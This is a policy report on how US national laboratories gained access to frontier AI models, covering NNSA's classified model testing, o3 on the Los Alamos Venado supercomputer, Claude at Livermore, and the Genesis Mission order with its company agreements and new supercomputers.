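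The instructions to NNSA moved the Claude pilot closer to a permanent service. NNSA had 120 days to develop the ability to test models quickly, including with Restricted Data. It was to build automated tests, provide a way for human red-teamers to question models, and arrange the secure transfer of companies' models to its facilities. Within 180 days, DOE had to be able to complete a first evaluation of a model no more than 30 days after NNSA received it. Testers would examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after retraining it to make it more capable. The second test matters because anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model in the same way.

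DOE also had to send the President an assessment at least once a year, summarising its findings and recommending any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. Officials therefore took seriously the possibility that a model could reveal secret information, a possibility that Khlaaf doubts. The memorandum did not require DOE to publish the assessment.

The memorandum left classified testing for chemical and biological weapons to a plan that DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up together. DOE was also to start a pilot project with facilities for the tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Any tester with its own weapons programme or offensive mission faces this difficulty, because an experiment that measures how much a model helps an attacker may look much like an attempt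 to use the model for an attack.

Biden assigned most of the testing by expertise instead of sending the strongest models to a single agency. An intelligence agency and a nuclear-weapons agency, NNSA, each had a part, and a civilian standards body dealt with the companies. The plan had two weaknesses. Developers took part voluntarily, so NNSA had a deadline for testing any model it received but could not require developers to submit one. The first testing deadlines also fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office, which left his successor to decide how much of the plan to carry out.

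### The TRAINS taskforce and the new administration

The AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 to put the memorandum into practice. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired the taskforce, and the first members included NSA, as part of the Defense Department, and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects such as nuclear security and critical infrastructure.

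Ten of the 17 national laboratories joined the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce at the start. One was Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a science laboratory, which sent the head of its investment in generative AI and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. In the laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024), Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment. The science laboratories could contribute without handling weapons secrets because many of the taskforce's subjects were open to unclassified research.

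After the change of administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISI kept the TRAINS taskforce going. By May 2026 the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies, who give feedback on the tests CAISI runs under its current agreements with developers (NIST, 2026).

President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the Biden memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces depend on single suppliers. NSPM-11 instructs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The administration did not abandon testing, however. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive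 order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents together as a turn towards caution after an initially hands-off approach to the industry.

The change removed the 2024 instructions that made NNSA the lead tester for nuclear risk and set its deadlines, so any continuing duty must now rest on the new memorandum or another authority. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the Secretary of Energy, among other officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, who received the 2024 memorandum and whose department runs CAISI and chairs TRAINS.

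## OpenAI's models on Venado and Claude at Livermore, 2025

In 2025 the laboratories began using frontier models for everyday research in addition to testing them for danger. Los Alamos obtained the weights of an OpenAI model and ran them on Venado, its newest supercomputer. Livermore gave its entire staff access to Claude for Enterprise, a commercial service that Anthropic runs. Both are weapons laboratories, and neither got its model before the public did.

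### The agreement of January 2025

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models, "o1 or another o-series model", on Venado. OpenAI described the deal as an agreement with the US national laboratories in general, but the hosted model was only for the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

OpenAI and Los Alamos presented the deal differently. OpenAI's announcement listed basic science, disease and power grid security as the first uses, and did not mention Los Alamos's plan to move Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national security in its headline and announced the planned move. Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement could have thought the project was mostly open science.

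Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred computing partner, but neither announcement explains what Microsoft would do on a machine that Los Alamos runs. Los Alamos did not mention Microsoft in January or in August, when it announced that the model was running.

The laboratory was already familiar with OpenAI's models. In October 2024 it published a report on o1-preview, an early version of o1, according to a timeline in OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* (2025). Staff across the national laboratories also regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, including designing quantum computing algorithms and new materials. The agreement added a model on a classified system, where weapons scientists could use it with secret data.

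OpenAI announced the deal at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, was also due to give an off-the-record demonstration of features that the company planned to release within the next two months. It was the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US officials before releasing it. The published terms of the Venado agreement did not include early access for the laboratories.

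OpenAI's cleared researchers are to review "use cases" in nuclear security. A use case is normally a type of task, such as looking for anomalies in X-ray images of a weapon component, so a reviewer could assess one without reading anybody's prompts. The announcement does not specify whether the reviewers may also read prompts and answers, or whether OpenAI can stop a project it objects to. The laboratory probably has some control over what the reviewers see, because people with a clearance may see a particular secret only if they also need it for their work.

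Neither party has published the price, the length of the agreement or whether OpenAI must supply newer models. The announcements also do not cover whether the laboratories may retrain the model on their own data, or whether they must delete the weights if the agreement ends. OpenAI cannot remotely disable the model on an isolated computer, but the laboratories could still lose it if the contract requires Los Alamos to delete the weights.

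### Venado and the delivery of o3

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado in Wisconsin and delivered it in March 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). The machine has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most of the calculation in a large AI model. Another 920 superchips contain only general-purpose processors. Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running o3, o1's successor, on the machine.

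Venado spent its first year on open research. Los Alamos National Laboratory described one team that used machine learning to predict the energy of atoms and the forces on them from their positions alone, which let it simulate many different materials atom by atom. The team was training its own models, which have little in common with a chatbot. The August announcement credited Venado with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in that first year. Those breakthroughs came from work like this, since o3 did not reach the machine until the year was over.

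Los Alamos National Laboratory had always intended to move Venado to a secure network. Mark Chadwick, who oversaw simulation and computation, said in the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that an OpenAI representative came to the laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. The precautions suited OpenAI, which was letting one of its most valuable trade secrets out of its own data centres. They also suited the laboratory, because delivering the files by hand avoided a network transfer that an intruder could attack.

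Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the secure network. Vox reports that it moved in August, after researchers had used the system for a wide range of science. Los Alamos implies an earlier date, since its article of 8 May described the machine as already moving and its August announcement placed the move "earlier this year". The move may have taken all summer. If Vox's sequence is right, scientists could have used o3 for unclassified work on Venado for just under four months at most.

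The move cut off a number of open research projects that depended on Venado. Partly to make up for the loss, Los Alamos planned two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned. As a weapons laboratory with only one suitable computer, Los Alamos had to choose between its open and secret work, and it chose the secret work. A science laboratory would rarely face that choice, because most of its research is unclassified.

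### What the weapons laboratories used o3 for

Staff at the three laboratories type questions to o3 from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Officials would not let Vox's reporter, Keating, question the model himself.

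The use officials mentioned most prominently was research on how plutonium ages. A nuclear weapon's core, called a pit, contains plutonium, whose radioactive decay slowly damages the metal's structure. Many American pits are decades old. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since, so weapons scientists cannot explode an old warhead to see whether it still works. Instead, they use laboratory experiments, computer simulations and records from the old tests. Grider described the simulations as giving a weapon "the disease that we want" and then blowing it up in 1,000 different ways.

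Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* (2025) reported that Venado was already helping with research on plutonium ageing when the laboratory announced that o3 was running. The official text was more cautious, listing plutonium ageing among the things Venado "will be used for", along with work on guardrails against biological threats. Both accounts describe the uses of the computer, which can run physics simulations and a language model as separate programs on the same chips. A physicist might ask o3 to write part of a simulation or look for patterns in its output, but the extent of o3's role in the plutonium research is not public.

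Other descriptions are just as general. In NNSA (2025), Teresa Robbins, the agency's acting head, said it was using its computers with AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox he hoped AI might help find an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or weapon components that are cheaper and safer to make. Neither the official announcements nor Vox names a finished scientific result that o3 produced. Such results could well exist on the classified network, but the public would not hear of them, so outsiders cannot count them in favour of the arrangement.

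Vox also reported that the model had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, and that records of the old tests were now training data for AI. It did not establish that anyone had trained o3 itself on them. The weights stay as OpenAI delivered them if o3 only reads secret documents that users supply. Retraining o3 on secret documents, however, might put Restricted Data in the new weights, and the laboratory could never return them to OpenAI's uncleared staff.

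Some of the laboratory's leaders also told Keating their views on AI risk. Geoff Fairchild, Lang's deputy, said he had no estimate of the chance that AI would lead to global catastrophe and had never discussed the question with colleagues. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, dismissed the idea that the laboratory was building anything like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. These officials saw o3 as a tool for their own work, which is reasonable for a user but would be a weakness in an organization overseeing a developer. They don't represent the whole laboratory, since their colleagues ran the biology experiment that tested how much OpenAI's models could help a novice.

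### How early the access was

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Los Alamos announced 134 days later that the model was running on the classified Venado. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before that announcement.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after o3's public release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | OpenAI and Los Alamos announce the agreement | 76 days before |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 | 0 |
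| May | The weights of o3 arrive at Los Alamos | 15 to 45 |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 113 |
| 28 August | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running on the classified Venado | 134 |

The wait may have been shorter than 134 days, because some staff may have used o3 on Venado earlier in the summer. But even if the briefcases had arrived on 1 May and the laboratory had run the model that afternoon, it would have been 15 days behind ChatGPT subscribers. Having the weights let the weapons laboratories control o3 and use it for secret work, but they got access after the public, and OpenAI's own staff had the model before anyone else.

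Los Alamos used to get the world's best computers before almost anyone else. In 1976 it received the Cray-1, then the world's fastest computer. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that with AI the laboratory is "not in a leadership role" for the first time on a really big scale. Private companies now develop the technology for commercial customers, and the laboratories adapt it afterwards.

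The January agreement's loose wording helped limit the delay, because "another o-series model" allowed OpenAI to send o3. If the agreement had specified o1, the laboratories would have received a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

Venado is isolated, so the model on it changes only when someone brings new files. Vox's April 2026 article mentions only o3 on Venado, which was almost a year old by then, and neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos appears to have announced a newer model there since. They may not publicise every update to a classified machine, so a later model could be running there.

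An isolated machine can still run a recent model. The weights of o3 reached Los Alamos within 45 days of the model's public release, and OpenAI could send each new model by courier. The wait between delivery and the August announcement was longer, between 89 and 119 days. Moving Venado to a new network and getting approval to use it there probably took much of that time. A second model might take less time because the network and procedures now exist, but only if OpenAI has agreed to supply one.

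### The trial day at nine laboratories

Most laboratory staff used frontier models running on the companies' own computers. The largest early trial was the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", which nine laboratories held on 28 February 2025. Six were science laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. The other three were Livermore, Los Alamos and Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy.

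OpenAI counted about 1,500 scientists, who asked more than 4,000 research questions in over 20,000 prompts. *It's Time to Jam*, a Brookhaven article by Plata and Yazak, puts attendance at more than 1,600. The scientists used several OpenAI models, including o3-mini, a smaller model related to o3. Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released to the public that week.

Each scientist brought a difficult problem from their own field and recorded their prompts, the model's answers and how well they thought it had done. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models* (2025) explains that the organisers also wanted material for benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing future models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the participants he hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in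 the coming years.

The scientists at Brookhaven were less impressed, at least with the models available then. More than 120 took part, and Plata and Yazak recorded several detailed verdicts.

Milinda Abeykoon works with an instrument that fires X-rays at a sample and records how they scatter. Moving the detector closer captures a wider range of angles but in less detail. Abeykoon wanted a program that would use a few measurements to simulate a pattern with both a wide range and fine detail. With the model's help, he wrote an early version that gave promising results but still needed testing on real data.

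Paul Baity chose a hard task whose result he could check. He asked the model to add quasiparticles, disturbances inside a material that behave like particles, to an existing physics program. The model quickly wrote the files defining the new particle, but it got the particle's spin wrong and could not work out which other files needed to change. Baity pointed it to the right ones and spent essentially the rest of the day fixing errors before he had code that modelled the interactions he wanted. He concluded that the model was useful for writing a bare-bones program or fixing a small bug, but that prompting it through a moderately complex task probably took as long as doing the work himself.

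Chuntian Cao tried to use the model to improve a simulation of how water scatters X-rays. The model explained the usual method correctly and produced standard values that matched published databases, but it did not solve the new part of the problem, on which there was little earlier research. Kuan-Chieh Hsu asked for new solutions to a computing problem without giving the model any data. He did not get what he wanted, but he found the model very good at collecting and summarising information.

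In these cases the models did best where many people had done similar work before and the scientist could check the answer. The evidence is thin because participants chose their own problems, nobody did the same task without AI for comparison, and OpenAI had an employee in the room at Brookhaven to help. The models are also more than a year and a half old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

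In *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), OpenAI promised a follow-up report with the findings. Its report on the event gives the numbers of participants and prompts but not how often the models were right. Brookhaven said the nine laboratories would pool their reviews and pass the feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

*EAIRA* (2025) describes an earlier session at Argonne, on 1 November 2024, in which researchers tried o1-preview through Argo, the laboratory's in-house chat service, and recorded 180 conversations. It reports that 82 per cent of respondents considered such models very important or critical to their team's success, and 59 per cent thought they significantly or noticeably improved productivity. About half compared the model to a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher.

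At least a fifth of the researchers therefore thought the models very important without reporting a noticeable gain in productivity, so part of their enthusiasm was probably for what the models might become. The survey also recorded opinions rather than results. *EAIRA* acknowledges that it did not identify which scientific skills the model had or lacked. To find out, the Argonne team went back to the conversations and kept 125 that had a usable transcript and a problem that required doctoral-level knowledge.

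Los Alamos has worked on more specific tests. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a large group of its scientists wrote questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers squeeze a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Other researchers can request the questions. A laboratory can run such tests on any model it can access, without holding the weights.

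### Claude at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley

Some weapons-laboratory staff had access to a company's model for ordinary office and research work well before o3 arrived. Sandia introduced SandiaAI Chat in May 2024, which Sandia National Laboratories (2025) described as the first service of its kind at a nuclear-weapons site. Employees could use it for sensitive but unclassified questions.

In July 2025, Livermore extended Claude for Enterprise from a pilot to the whole laboratory. About 10,000 people would have access, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025). Some 3,200 scientists and operational staff had already tried Claude at an event in March.

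Claude's intended uses include analysing data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which helps the authorities respond to nuclear, chemical and biological incidents. Staff could also use it for research on fusion energy, new materials for 3D printing and ways to detect biological threats. Claude can take in hundreds of documents or a program of more than 100,000 lines in a single query, which would suit a laboratory with a lot of old reports and code. The service logs use and lets the laboratory decide which employees can use which functions.

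Anthropic named nuclear deterrence among the fields that would benefit and wrote that teams might share insights across classified and unclassified projects, but it did not describe an installation on a classified network like the one at Los Alamos. The announcement was also an advertisement, and it ended by inviting other organisations to contact the company's public-sector team. It described what Claude could do for Livermore but reported no measured gain in speed, accuracy or scientific output.

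Lawrence Berkeley, a science laboratory, also made Claude available, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), which gave no start date or number of users. Similar services suit much of a science laboratory's work, because a physicist who intends to publish her data risks less by sending it to a company's computer.

### Company-run services compared with a hosted copy

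Livermore staff could use Claude for unclassified questions. They could also use o3 for classified ones, because Livermore shares Venado.

Company-run services gave scientists newer models. On the trial day, scientists used a Claude model within a week of its public release, whereas the three weapons laboratories waited up to 134 days for o3. A company can also replace the model on its own computers without sending anyone to the laboratory. This helps most research, but a scientist who must repeat last year's analysis exactly, perhaps because a judgement about a warhead depends on it, needs a model that has not changed. The weights on Venado stay the same until someone replaces them, while a company may alter or retire the version she used.

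The hosted copy was much better for secret work because weapons scientists using Venado can include the classified measurements needed to ask useful questions. It was also riskier for OpenAI, because the weights of a company-run service never leave the company's control. Once OpenAI had delivered o3 to Los Alamos, keeping the weights secret depended on the laboratory's guards and rules as well as OpenAI's own.

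Neither the Venado agreement nor Livermore's arrangement with Anthropic has a published price, so outsiders can't properly compare their costs. Vox reported that a supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now lasts about three to five years, down from five or six. Grider said he had never expected to spend so much of his time thinking about power and water. Los Alamos already owned Venado for other reasons, so only part of the hardware cost can be attributed to o3. Open research projects also lost the use of the machine, which no price would reflect.

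A subscription avoids most of this, but the early prices may not last. Axios reported that the major AI companies had offered their services to the federal government cheaply in 2025 because they hoped for wide adoption. Once an agency's staff depend on a model, the agency will find it hard to refuse a higher price. Grider's remark about how fast people became dependent on o3 suggests that such dependence could develop within months.

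The two routes also differ in who can withdraw the model. Anthropic could have ended Livermore's service at any time, subject to its contract. OpenAI cannot turn off o3 on Venado, although it can refuse to supply a successor. It was the government that interrupted Livermore's use of Claude, when President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Livermore would have had to comply even if it had held the weights, because NNSA laboratories must follow lawful instructions from the Secretary of Energy, whoever owns the computer.

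## The Genesis Mission order and the company agreements, late 2025

Until late 2025, the laboratories got access to frontier models through deals with individual companies. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that brought all 17 laboratories into one national programme of AI for science, the Genesis Mission. Within four weeks, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements with DOE to support it. The order gave the laboratories a leading part in the government's AI research but did not entitle them to use any company's model.

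### The order's purpose and the platform

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the United States as in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which it credits as a basis for DOE and its laboratories. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared the effort to the Moon landings. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told reporters the mission was the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Scientific American.

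The comparison fits the mission's urgency better than its organisation, because private companies own the leading AI models. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, gave Congress a related reason for working with companies when he testified that the private sector carries out nearly 70 per cent of the country's $1 trillion in annual research and development (Gil, 2025, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*).

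The order requires DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a system that connects commercial cloud computers and the laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. The platform must include AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent might propose a new alloy, send the recipe to a robotic laboratory, read the measurements and choose the next recipe. Gil called these cycles "closed loops".

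The order mainly covers scientific foundation models, which are large models that researchers train on scientific data and then adapt to particular problems. Such a model might predict how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor but be unable to write an email. The order does not mention general-purpose products such as ChatGPT or Claude. They could still be part of the platform, because the order also required DOE to list computing resources available through industry and choose an initial set of models, but did not require it to train all of those models itself.

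Most of the deadlines fell in the order's first nine months. Counting from 24 November 2025 gives these dates:

| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | DOE lists at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | DOE identifies computing, storage and networks, including those of industry partners |
| Up to 90 | 22 February 2026 at the latest, if DOE's list was on time | The science adviser reviews the list and works with other agencies to expand it |
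| 120 | 24 March 2026 | DOE identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | DOE seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | DOE sends the President its first annual report |

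The challenges had to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by the August deadline, and only if it had the money, so an honest attempt that failed would arguably have met the requirement.

### Who leads the mission

Energy Secretary Wright is responsible for the mission inside DOE. He may appoint a senior political official to run it day to day, and he chose Gil. The science adviser, Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body where departments set science policy together.

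The order puts civilian officials in charge of the platform and does not mention the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon can take part, but only as any other agency can. This is one of the clearer official choices in favour of the laboratories, although it concerns a research programme and does not settle who should receive a dangerous model first.

The order also left existing legal authority intact, so it did not give Gil the power to command staff at the weapons laboratories. NNSA joined willingly, and its administrator, Brandon Williams, endorsed the mission on the first day and promised to use AI to strengthen nuclear deterrence. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that a week later NNSA asked industry for ideas on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". The Department of Energy included the safety and reliability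 of the nuclear stockpile among the mission's aims. A company that joined this "AI for science" programme might therefore help a fusion physicist at Princeton or a weapons designer at Los Alamos.

### The clauses on outside partners

The order requires the Secretary to arrange for agencies to work with companies, universities and other partners in ways that protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit". One such arrangement is a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a laboratory and an outside organisation contribute to a joint project.

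The Secretary has four further tasks:

- write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on using data and sharing models;
- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results, including inventions that come from experiments an AI system directs;
- impose uniform cybersecurity and data rules on outside partners, who must also obey the laws on classified information, privacy and exports;
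- set procedures for vetting anyone who wants to use the platform.

None of the four has a deadline. The order leaves later policies to settle the hardest questions, such as who owns a material that a company's model designed from a laboratory's data. *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, therefore advised companies to watch for DOE guidance on eligibility, data access and compliance.

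The order's protections mostly limit what a partner can take from the government, which is sensible because the platform will hold proprietary and possibly classified data. The order does not similarly protect the government's use of a partner's model. No clause obliges a company to hand over a model, provide one before its public release or keep supplying it. The closest provision is the instruction to write agreements on sharing models, which a company can decline to sign.

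This gap is unsurprising because an executive order directs the executive branch. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, pointed out that the order could not itself provide new funding or legal authority, and that the full plan would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners. A laboratory would need a contract to guarantee access to next year's best model.

### What the 24 organisations signed

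On 18 December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations and held a meeting with industry at the White House. The signatories included the frontier model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta. The chip companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia also signed, as did cloud providers including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and smaller companies such as Periodic Labs.

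All 24 documents were memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do together, often before they negotiate a contract. Neither party has to deliver anything unless the wording creates binding duties. The bar for signing was low. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories either had active projects with the department or its laboratories or had expressed interest in response to a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks for ideas without promising to buy anything. The department's own description of the signatories as "organizations interested in collaborating" was more accurate than Kratsios's description of the agreements as "24 new research partnerships".

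The department also promised that anything the partners produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic". Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* took this to mean that DOE wanted to avoid depending on one supplier's technology. Because the list included several model developers, a laboratory that lost access to one company's model might be able to use another's.

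Of the company announcements, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) is the most explicit about how little its memorandum settled. It describes a framework for sharing information and a path to "potential follow-on agreements", which would define and govern any project. OpenAI names fusion energy as a possible subject but promises no new model, date or number of users. Most of the announcement recounts earlier work, including the biology study and the models on Venado.

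The week before, Gil had told Congress that NNSA's partnership with OpenAI had put "one of the most powerful AI models in the world" on classified systems. He did not name the model. If he meant o3, the description was generous by then, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 four months earlier.

Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" but wrote only that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers. The engineers would build agents, connections between Claude and scientific instruments, and packaged instructions for specialised research tasks. Anthropic suggested that Claude could draw on 50 years of DOE research to find patterns that people had missed. It also hoped to speed up energy permit reviews and help detect biological threats. The company described the next stage as "potential future arrangements" and did not promise early access.

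Google made the firmest offer. Kohli and Lue (2025), in *Google DeepMind & DOE Partner on Genesis*, promised "an accelerated access program for scientists at all 17 DOE National Laboratories". It began that day with AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents built on Google's Gemini model search the literature and propose hypotheses. Google reported that the system had suggested existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, which laboratory experiments then supported. Three more tools would follow in early 2026:

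- AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms;
- AlphaGenome, a model that helps interpret DNA;
- WeatherNext, a family of weather-forecasting models.

"Accelerated" could mean several things, and Kohli and Lue do not specify whom the laboratories would be ahead of. Google had announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and AlphaGenome in June, so neither would be new when it reached the laboratories, though their scientists might still have received the tools before other customers. The laboratories could also use Gemini 3, then Google's strongest model, through a government version of its commercial service, but Google had launched that model a month earlier. AI co-scientist ran on Google's cloud, and the company did not offer to install any model weights at a laboratory.

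Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in the planned Argonne machines, signed a memorandum to "outline priorities". Josephakis's *NVIDIA, US Government to Boost AI Infrastructure and R&D Investments* lists subjects including robotics, fusion, quantum computing and open-source AI, but no budget or timetable.

Some partners already had projects under way. Amazon Web Services and Idaho National Laboratory had started a collaboration in July 2025, and Power Magazine reported that the laboratory had built a prototype in which AI agents help engineers design and analyse reactors. Such projects are better evidence of cooperation than the memorandums because the partners had already agreed to do the work.

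In these announcements, no company promised the laboratories a model before its general release, an unreleased model, or access that the company could not end. In that last respect, the companies offered less than OpenAI had already given Los Alamos, which had a copy of o3 that OpenAI could not switch off.

### The computers built with AMD and Nvidia

The more tangible gain for the laboratories from companies that autumn was computing hardware. In late October, about a month before the order, DOE announced two large computers at each of two science laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne. A laboratory needs machines like these to run a large model for many users or to train its own.

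| Computer | Laboratory | Size | Who pays | Division of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD graphics processors | AMD and DOE | Half for Genesis, half for AMD and paying partners |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Much faster than Frontier, the laboratory's existing flagship | DOE, through a competitive purchase | No company share announced |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia graphics processors | Government and industry | Shared, proportions not announced |
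| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia graphics processors | Government and industry | Shared, proportions not announced |

Lux was the first example of an arrangement in which a company invests in a government computer and receives some of its computing time. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) claimed that this would cut the time to set up a computer from years to months. Lux was due in early 2026, and Discovery, which DOE bought in the traditional way, was due in 2028. The two machines represented more than $1 billion of public and private investment.

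The ownership of Lux is unclear, as none of the accounts cited here names its legal owner. *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) reproduces a Reuters report in which a DOE official said the department would host both Oak Ridge computers while the companies supplied "the machines and capital spending". That account is incomplete, because the department described Discovery as an ordinary purchase and Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE" in Lux.

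The laboratory operates Lux for DOE and measures its use in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on a group of eight graphics processors. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, half of them for the Genesis Mission. AMD uses some of the other half for development and testing and offers some to public or private partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously.

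This arrangement gets the government a computer sooner, but it also makes the laboratory a host for outside parties. A developer considering putting valuable model weights on Lux would need to know who else was using the machine and how well Oak Ridge separated its users. Lux's security controls allow export-restricted data but are not meant for classified information. The machine could therefore support open science and some sensitive work, but not the weapons research done on Venado.

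Argonne's Solstice will have about 25 times as many graphics processors as Lux, though the chips are of different makes. Equinox, also at Argonne, was due in 2026, while DOE gave no delivery date for Solstice. Oracle, the other company in the partnership, agreed to immediately provide AI computing from its existing resources. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* also describes three smaller systems, mostly for running models that have already been trained.

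Solstice could change the laboratories' position more than any of the memorandums. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), scientists would use the Argonne machines to "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". A laboratory that trained its own frontier model would hold the weights from the start, and no company could withdraw them. But the laboratory would need specialist engineers, suitable data and months of computing time. DOE did not disclose how much of Solstice its partners would use.

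### Praise, criticism and DOE's answers

Analysts generally thought DOE was a sensible choice to lead the mission. LawAI cited the department's laboratories, supercomputers and range of scientific skills, and saw a chance for the government to learn enough about AI-driven science to govern it. It also called for better oversight of research that could be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes, a risk that grows when AI systems can run experiments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the ambition was warranted but doubted that the government could coordinate universities, companies, states and federal agencies. Earlier attempts had struggled or failed. The center also warned that the mission might transform the national laboratories without changing the rest of American science.

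The most common complaint was about money. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the order committed none. On 10 December DOE announced more than $320 million in awards. Its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) presented them as the start of work on the platform. The awards included $30 million for an Argonne-based consortium building self-improving scientific models and $40 million for four laboratories to create a service for distributing models and data. But Zhang found that some of the awards came from competitions that had opened in 2024, so the total overstated the new effort.

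Gil defended the programme before the House science committee the same day. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on its energy subcommittee, liked the mission's goals but said the administration was undermining them. The administration had proposed a 7 per cent cut to the Office of Science and had ended billions of dollars of grants. Republicans on the committee pointed to the July 2025 budget law, which provided $150 million for scientific AI models and $115 million for AI at NNSA. The money helped start the mission but did not address Ross's concern about the scientists and projects that DOE had already lost.

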